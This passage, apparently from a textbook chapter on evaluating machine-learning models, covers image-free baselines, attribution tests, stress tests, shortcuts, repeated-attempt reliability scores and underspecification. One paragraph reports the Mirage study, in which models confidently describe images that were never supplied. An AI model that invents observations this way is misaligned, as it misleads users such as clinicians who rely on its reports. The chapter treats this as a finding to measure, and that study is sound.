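| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

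Scores on the JAMA benchmark depend little on the images, but that may be legitimate. Clinicians rated most of this benchmark as answerable from the text, and a doctor with a good case history can often name the disease before seeing the scan. GPT-5's 86.6% is therefore not a measure of how well it reads images.

The results on the 175 image-dependent questions are harder to explain, because many ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The answer options seem to provide part of the cue. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%, exactly the rate expected from guessing. Some questions may have been in the model's training data, or the original wrong options may cluster around the right one in a recognisable way. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik (2026) found in *Polish Medical Visual Question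 Answering* that newer models, including GPT-5.6, also beat chance on Polish specialist exams when given only the answer options.

GPT-4o often refused to answer, so its 3.4% doesn't mean that it was worse at guessing. A doctor would want a system to refuse when a scan is missing. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, and warnings separately from refusals. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model flagged the image as blank on 35 of 60 Italian exam questions but declined to answer only four to six.

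Many models don't mention that an image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about images that they hadn't attached. Models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the non-existent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and, when asked about a brain scan, reported a large stroke. Most models described missing images more often when given a common test instruction to rely on the visual evidence. In a clinic, an upload could fail without anyone noticing, because the reply would look normal.

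Asadi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with and without images. MedXpertQA-MM has medical exam questions, MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MMMU-Pro has questions from 30 academic subjects. The scores without images are calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

| Model | MedXpertQA-MM, with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without | MicroVQA, with images | MicroVQA, without | MMMU-Pro, with images | MMMU-Pro, without |
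|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 61.5% | 43.8% | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 63.5% | 44.9% | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 68.8% | 32.1% | 81.0% | 44.6% |

The designers of MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, so the scores of 45% to 50% support Feng and colleagues' warning. But Asadi and colleagues overstate their case when they write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. Questions on the two medical and biological benchmarks have five options, so guessing could account for about 20 points of each score without images.

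Luck matters even more for the proposed remedy, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each benchmark. But if three models guessed independently among five options, with no cues, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Much of the deletion may therefore be due to lucky guesses rather than flaws in the benchmark.

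The filter also favours questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1, even with the images, scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are meant only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. An evaluation that asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how well a model can score without the images. The researchers also infer that the model works differently when it assumes there is an image, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

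### Does the model use the image?

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it beat all the leading image models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This partial-input baseline, like those of 2018, is strong evidence that the questions contain cues, but it isn't evidence that the larger models use those cues, since those models may never have been trained on ReXVQA.

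*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes between cues in a dataset and a model's reliance on them. Withholding the image from a trained model is a closer test of reliance, but a model that can answer from the text alone might still use the image when it has one. A more direct test is to replace the image with one that calls for a different answer.

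Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They replaced each X-ray with one that made the opposite answer correct. One model answered yes whatever the image showed, and another changed its answers in ways that didn't follow the correct label. Four systems did use the image, but kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap made them wrong. A model given only the text scored 55.3%, more than two of the models that also had the image.

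How much images help also depends heavily on the exam. In *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese licensing exams, images raised the accuracy of commercial models by 5.7 points on questions for physicians and by 39.8 points on questions for public health nurses. A small gain from images on one exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use them.

### Masking pixels and retraining

Leaving an image out turns the task into a text question, which these models have met many times in training. Masking part of an image is different, because it can produce pictures unlike any the model has seen. Unfamiliar input normally lowers accuracy, so it can't easily explain why a model does well without some information. It can explain why a model does badly, which makes a drop in accuracy ambiguous. (Unnatural replacement values inside a network cause the same problem.)

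This ambiguity matters for attribution methods, which rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a model's output. A quick way to check such a ranking is to mask the top pixels and see how much accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how misleading this check can be. Their network correctly classified 76.7% of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.5%. The missing information accounted for only about 13 of the 76 points lost, and the rest came from the unfamiliar look of the masked images.

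Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this comparison:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each masked training set and score them on the matching test set.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random pixels.

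A better ranking should make accuracy fall more. Three widely used methods did no better than random, although they had seemed to work in tests without retraining. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better than random.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, and used a collection of small images because even this would have taken too much computation on ImageNet.

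Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they score isn't the one they used to rank the pixels, and *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about any particular model. For the skin lesion model that relied on surgical ink, an accurate attribution method would highlight the ink. But after researchers mask the ink, a new network can learn to use the lesion itself and may score almost as well, so ROAR would give the method a poor score even though it was right about the original model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also pick up cues from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a bird-shaped hole can suggest that the image showed a bird.

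Song, Cha and Seo present the best-supported objection to ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). They blurred the importance maps before masking. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, and a better score after blurring can't mean the map is more informative. Yet one blurring filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, although some of the differences were small.

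The likely reason is the shape of the mask. When networks were retrained on photographs of birds with half of the pixels masked at random, their accuracy was still 71%, but it was only 28% when the mask was a single random rectangle of the same area. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps much more easily than one large hole. Neither mask depends on the model, so a method that highlights compact regions can beat ROAR's random-pixel control because of its mask shape alone. Random patches of similar size and shape would be a fairer control.

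## Changing the input in controlled ways

Testers can also keep the input complete and change one property, such as the name at the end of a letter or the sharpness of a photograph. As with any stress test, they first state the behaviour they expect, for example that changing the customer's name never changes which department receives a complaint. A single complaint that the model sends to delivery when Anna signs it and to billing when Ahmed signs it disproves this.

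Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the engineers change the name in 300 randomly chosen complaints and the sorter never assigns a different department. The name could still affect the assignment in 1% of all complaints, since a sorter with that flaw would pass this test about one time in twenty.

### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types of stress test, which differ in what the tester compares.

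A stratified evaluation compares subgroups of an ordinary test set. The tester picks a feature A, such as the language of a complaint, and splits the test set D′ into one part for each value a of that feature:

D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a},

where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct answer. The tester then calculates the same score for every part. In *Gender Shades* (2018), for example, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A stratified evaluation needs no new inputs, but small groups give imprecise scores. If only 80 of the retailer's 2,000 test complaints are badly misspelled and the sorter gets 85% of them right, the standard error for that group is four points.

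A shifted evaluation compares a model's average performance on the training distribution P with its average performance on a distribution P′ that differs from P in some specific way. The tester can create data for P′ by applying a transformation T to each input x and keeping its label y, which gives pairs (T(x), y). The tester can also collect new data differently, for instance with another camera. Newly collected data is more realistic, but it may differ from the old data in several ways at once, which makes a drop in accuracy harder to explain.

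The best-known example with transformed inputs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They damaged ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow and digital noise, at five levels of severity. The network ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, an older network, on undamaged photographs and 77% as many on damaged ones. The damage lowered both networks' accuracy by about the same number of points.

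A contrastive evaluation compares versions of the same example. The tester takes an input xᵢ and applies several transformations Tⱼ from a collection T, which gives a matched set

zᵢ = (Tⱼ(xᵢ)) for every Tⱼ in T.

The score depends on how the model's outputs within each set relate to one another. The name test is contrastive because it compares the model's output for Anna's complaint with its output for the same complaint from Ahmed.

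A tester can often use the same edited inputs for a shifted or a contrastive evaluation. In the shifted evaluation of the complaint sorter described earlier, swapping letters in 2,000 complaints lowered accuracy from 91% to 74%, a net loss of 340 correct answers. A contrastive evaluation would compare each complaint with its misspelled copy, and might show that 380 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Those 40 are worth reading, because a typing error shouldn't help. They may be complaints in which a misleading word, such as "refund", became unreadable.

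### Building a matched set

The tester first chooses one property of the input to vary and decides whether the right answer should change. Suppose a model sends customer complaints to departments. Replacing "my kettle arrived broken" with "my toaster arrived broken" should leave the complaint with the faulty goods department, but replacing the original sentence with "my kettle hasn't arrived" should send the complaint to delivery.

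A good test includes both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. A sorter that sends everything to billing never changes its answer, so it passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. One that picks departments at random will often change its answer when it should, though not always to the right one.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues turned controlled input changes into a general testing method called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Users list the abilities a language program needs, such as handling negation, and write up to three kinds of test for each. Invariance tests use edits that shouldn't affect the output. Directional tests use edits that should push the output a particular way. For example, adding "I hated the food" to a review shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known answers.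 In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Templates with slots for names and products produce variants with little effort and give precise control, but the sentences tend to be stilted and alike. Careful editing by hand gives more natural variants. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. The creators of ten datasets made small changes to their own test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. Models did worse on these contrast sets than on the original items, by up to 25%.

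People should then check the variants, preferably without seeing the intended answers, because edits can easily change more than the tester intended. For example, changing "kettle" to "gift card" in a complaint about a broken product may turn it into a billing problem. Mistakes like this distort the results more when the tester scores whole sets. If 5% of the variants have the wrong answer recorded, and these errors are independent, about 19% of sets of four contain at least one error, so a perfect sorter would pass only about 81% of the sets.

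Scoring by set gives credit only when the model answers every variant in a set correctly. Suppose a sorter is tested on 400 complaints, in 100 sets of four, and gets 380 right. It passes 80 sets if the 20 errors fall in 20 different sets, but 95 if they fill five sets. Its accuracy on individual complaints is 95% either way. A model that fails on one variant in each of many sets probably depends on details that shouldn't matter, while one that fails on a few whole sets probably has trouble with those particular problems.

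When an edit shouldn't change the answer, the tester can also count how often the model's answers differ between versions of the same input, without knowing the correct answers. The retailer could run this test on thousands of unlabelled complaints. But a sorter that sends every version of a complaint to the same wrong department would get a perfect score.

The choice of starting examples can cause a drop in accuracy by itself. Suppose a model always answers half of the items correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the others. Its accuracy is 75%. If a tester keeps only the items it got right on one attempt, a third of them will be lucky guesses, and accuracy on a second attempt will be about 83%, even with no edits. A tester who edits the items before the second attempt could easily blame the edits for the drop from 100%. Running the originals again alongside the variants prevents this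 mistake.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but isn't what the task is about. Surgical ink was a shortcut for diagnosing skin lesions, and words like "nobody" and "sleeping" were shortcuts for spotting contradictions. To find out whether a trained model uses a shortcut, testers need examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote such examples for HANS, the test set introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models for natural language inference predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. That rule usually gives the right answer on MultiNLI, the models' training dataset. Of the training pairs with this overlap, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not.

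HANS has 30,000 pairs of sentences made from templates, and the hypothesis always reuses words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, the best of the four models McCoy and colleagues tested, scored about 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, the models got nearly all the entailed pairs right, but their accuracy on the other pairs was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

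Averaging the two halves would have hidden this pattern, because a score slightly over 50% looks like guessing, even though the models gave the same answer almost every time. Scores far below chance are good evidence of a shortcut, since a model that was only confused by odd sentences would be unlikely to get nearly all of them wrong.

The models did much better on HANS when McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training data. Their earlier failure therefore doesn't show that they were unable to learn the distinction, since the original training data rarely required it. After the added training, though, a good score on HANS is weaker evidence of understanding, because a model can score well by learning the templates.

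### The same problem with different numbers

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used in one of the agent studies above, has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers may be in models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, tests whether models can still solve the problems after small changes. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Each problem takes the same steps to solve in every version, so a model that can work through them should do about equally well on all 50.

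Average accuracy was 0.3 to 9.2 points lower on the new versions than on the original questions, depending on the model. GPT-4o had the smallest drop, from 95.2% to 94.9%. Scores also varied between versions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scored about 15 points higher on its best version than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took results like these as evidence that models match patterns from their training data rather than reason.

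Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that chance could explain much of this variation. A score of 80% on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of four points. Among 50 such scores, the highest and lowest will typically differ by about 18 points. The versions of GSM-Symbolic share their templates, which should make the chance variation somewhat smaller, but a gap of 15 points is still not unusual.

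The average drop is harder to dismiss because accuracy fell for so many models, but they all answered the same 100 original questions, so their results aren't independent. If the original numbers happened to make the arithmetic easier, all the models would lose some accuracy on the new questions without having memorised anything. Comparing the models on original and new questions of equal arithmetic difficulty would help to separate memorisation from this effect.

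Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on problems with an added statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, they added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The added statements lowered accuracy by up to 65%, far too much to be chance. This failure is different from sensitivity to names and numbers. School problems rarely contain numbers that don't matter, so a model may have learned to use every number it finds. Some pupils probably do the same, and testing them on the same problems would show how much of the effect is specific to language models.

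More recent models still lose accuracy when someone rewords a familiar test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The accuracy of six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

The paper attributes much of the drop to familiarity with the published wording. It estimates that at least 13.8% of MMLU questions had leaked into training data, and 18.1% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. But leakage is probably not the whole explanation, because the largest drops came in law and ethics rather than in these subjects. The answer to a legal or ethical question often depends on its exact wording, so some of the changes may have made these questions harder or altered their answers.

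### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind published a larger test of small variations, *Humanity's First Exam*, on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It contains 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

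*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes families of four prompts, each built from one seed prompt. The other three prompts change the seed's wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Each family is therefore a matched set of prompts that test the same skill, even though their right answers may differ.

Kelly and colleagues score repeated attempts as well as variants. They build on pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of agents that serve customers of a simulated shop and airline. GPT-4o succeeded at less than half of the τ-bench tasks on a single attempt, and in the shop it had less than a 25% chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight. The more common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one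 of k attempts succeeds. If pᵢ is the chance of success on item i in one attempt, and attempts at the same item are independent,

pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ over all items

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all items.

For an item with a 50% chance of success, four attempts give a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. Which measure is better depends on the use. A mathematician who can check proofs may be happy with one good proof out of four, but a retailer needs the sorter to get each complaint right on its only attempt.

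Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. For example, six attempts can form 15 groups of four. One failure leaves five groups with only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 drops from 100% to 33%. Two failures lower it to 7%, and three to zero. Faisal reports that the researchers ran every prompt six times, without web search, code or a system prompt.

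For Humanity's First Exam, "family pass^4" requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in all. The best-case measure, family pass@4, is how often a model can solve a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and all had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

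OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of those scores, and Faisal reports that it was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's own flagship, scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

With only 136 families, these scores aren't precise to a tenth of a point. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single prompts. This is the right choice, because a model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail others in the same family. For Astra's 92.4%, the standard error should be about two points, so small differences between leading models are weak evidence that one is better.

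### Why failures cluster

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts all succeed is p¹⁶.

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of 16 successes out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97.8% | 70% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If attempts were independent, even a model that is right 99% of the time would fail about 15% of families. The top five models did as well as that on average, with lower success rates of 96% to 98%. Astra's 97.8% success rate would give a family pass^4 of only 70% if its attempts were independent, but it achieved 92.4%.

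Attempts aren't independent across the whole test because some prompts are much harder for a model than others. Consider two imaginary models that are right 97.8% of the time. One has a 2.2% chance of error on every prompt and would pass about 95 of the 136 families. The other always fails the same 12 prompts and gets the other 532 right. If those 12 prompts belong to 12 different families, it passes 124 families, or 91.2%.

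Astra's 92.4% is about 126 families, so it behaves much more like the imaginary model that fails the same prompts every time. Its score is slightly higher than that model's, which suggests that some of Astra's errors fall in the same family. Astra did not fail any family completely, since its family pass@4 was 100%.

This affects how to interpret the Family Reliability Gap, which Kelly and colleagues define as the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4. They present the gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models, as a way to tell whether models lack an ability or fail to use it consistently. If one success anywhere in a family is enough for family pass@4, a wide gap can come from random errors or from variants that the model can never solve. For example, the imaginary model that always fails the same 12 prompts would have a gap of 8.8 points, although its result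 on each prompt never changes between attempts.

Occasional and consistent errors call for different remedies. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, asking it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 97%. On a question it gets right only 30% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy to about 22% if the wrong answers agree. Asking again doesn't help with a question the model always gets wrong. Publishing pass^4 for individual prompts as well as for families would help distinguish these errors, because a prompt that a model always fails has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of zero, while one that it sometimes fails has a higher pass@4 than pass^4.

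Clustering also affects estimates of how well agents will do on long tasks. Rojas warns that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. If errors were independent, it would fail more than half of tasks once they reached about 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 35 at 98%. But if errors cluster, many long tasks will contain no difficult step and succeed, while a few will fail almost every time. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it and make things worse. Humanity's First Exam can't show which of these happens, because all of its prompts need only a single reply.

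### Images and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. According to Rojas, misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, but even allowing for this, the error rate on those prompts must be about twice as high as on text-only prompts, or higher if some of the other errors also involved images.

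Giving the models more time to reason before answering helped much less with these visual errors than with text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because a model can check a calculation by working through it again, but if it misread the picture at the start, for example by miscounting the mugs, longer reasoning will often begin from the same mistake.

The overall scores depend a good deal on how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd to people. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at simple questions in general. This selection also put those five models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, at a disadvantage. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading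 models over the previous six months. Some of that progress may be real, but newer models would probably score higher on questions chosen because older models failed them, even if the newer models were no more reliable.

The questions are also somewhat harder for people than the publicity suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the seeds in the final test, about 37% of them had one wrong answer among the four raters. The best models scored above 90.8% on single attempts, though they answered the variants as well as the seeds. People may have missed different questions through inattention, while the models tend to fail the same ones repeatedly. To compare their reliability, the researchers would need to give people the whole families too, more than once.

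## Models with equal test scores that fail differently

A stress test scores one trained model. If the retailer retrains its complaint sorter on the same complaints and changes only the seed, the new sorter may get the same score on the held-out test set but do much better or worse on misspelled complaints. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where one training procedure can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. Engineers can't distinguish such models by their held-out scores, so which one they get depends on chance.

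### Two forecasts from the same early cases

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic S/N is close to 1, so

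dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I.

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and D separately.

Suppose 10 people are infected in a city of one million, and infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, which doubles them about once a week. Two invented diseases fit this equally well:

| | Short illness | Long illness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 days | 20 days |
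| β | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People infected on day 30 | about 200 | about 200 |
| People infected at the peak | about 15,000 | about 300,000 |

Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), and the infected share of the population is then 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). Since βD is 1.2 for the short illness and 3 for the long one, the long illness's peak is twenty times as high. A forecaster who has only the first month's cases can't tell which peak to expect.

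D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the model itself, so the equations were right. They then used gradient descent to fit β and D to the early counts. The fitted values, and therefore the forecast, depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

### Retraining with only the seed changed

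Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset equally well, but producing a few is easy. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system many times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests on every copy and checked how much the results differed, whether held-out scores predicted the differences, and whether the differences were too consistent to be noise.

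They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. The stress tests were four ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest severity, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

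| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Scores on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points, compared with about half a point on ordinary images. ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which copies would handle the corruptions best. The copies' scores varied much less under changes in brightness, so how underspecified a system is can depend on the condition being tested.

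Models with similar average scores can also disagree on individual photographs. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs, although their overall accuracy on ObjectNet barely varied.

The medical results are less clear, partly because there were only ten copies of each model. Copies of a model that detected eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Copies of a model that classified skin conditions seemed to vary more than chance would explain for one of four skin types (p = 0.03). That result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

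For language, they trained five copies of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. On the task of identifying which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each model's preference for "he" or "she" followed the share of women in an occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, slightly wider than the range earlier researchers had found across different types of system (0.31 to 0.55).

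The same five copies of BERT, fine-tuned for natural language inference, scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI. Those scores had almost no correlation with accuracy on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut (a rank correlation of 0.07), but they did correlate with accuracy on misspelled sentences (0.40 to 0.43). Scores on different stress tests were also mostly only weakly correlated with one another, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

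### A thousand genetic predictors

Underspecification can occur even without a neural network or a random seed. Doctors can estimate a patient's risk of some conditions by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects the risk. A common solution is to group these variants and use one from each group.

D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of representative genetic variants. They trained the predictors on mostly British participants. The predictors performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

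A likely reason is that variants that occur together in one population may not do so in another. A stand-in for the variant that matters may then work well in Britain but not elsewhere. The usual rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than random selection on the British data, but no better on the other group. A researcher who picked the best of the 1,000 by its British test score would therefore have learned very little about how well it works for other patients.

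### Chance or the training data

The skin lesion model that relied on surgical ink failed for a different reason. Relying on the ink improved predictions on the training data, so any model that made full use of that data would do the same. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Retraining with a new seed should produce another model with the same fault.

The pattern across seeds therefore helps to separate the two causes. Suppose the retailer trains ten sorters that all score 91% on held-out complaints. If all ten score between 73% and 75% on misspelled ones, changing the seed won't help, and the engineers should look at the data or the design. If the scores range from 66% to 84%, the same data and design can produce a much better sorter, and the engineers need a way to select it. (These figures are invented.)

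Many failures have both causes. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, and even the best of the 50 copies probably scored only about 25%. Every copy had most of this loss, so choosing a good seed would have recovered only a small part of it.

A fault that appears with every seed may still be avoidable with the same data, because the copies also share a design and training method. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) found more varied models by training several at once and penalising them for relying on the same features. For questions about photographs, this produced three models that agreed on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture. Ordinary training with new seeds might never have produced all three.

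An ablation can check this more directly. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. Sicker patients often have blood tests outside the normal morning round, so the time of a test is a clue to how worried the staff are. The researchers shifted the times in the test data and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts for different copies of the model. Two copies that differed only in their seed also changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any time stamps predicted kidney injury just as well on the held-out data, which suggests that a model could use the time of a test but didn't need it.

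When a system is underspecified, adding a requirement shouldn't lower held-out accuracy, since some of the equally good models already meet it. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested this with the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. They used two standard types of model to predict ten-year survival. Both sometimes predicted a better chance of survival for a patient at a more advanced stage of cancer, with everything else equal, and the two differed on the effect of stage. The researchers asked clinicians which factors should only raise or only lower the chance of survival, and built those rules into one of the model types. Its predictions then followed the rules and were no less accurate. By contrast, a rule that prevented a model from using the surgical ink would lower its score on held-out images.

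### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Underspecification would matter less if engineers could simply choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy and expect it to be the best under shifted conditions too. There is good evidence that this often works. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. They first converted both figures with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points then often lay close to a straight line:

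Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

The line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data explained 99.6% of the variance for 219 ImageNet models scored on a newly collected version of the test set. It explained 98.4% for 162 satellite-image classifiers scored on the worst-performing region in later years. Models usually lost accuracy under the shift, but those that were more accurate on ordinary data remained more accurate.

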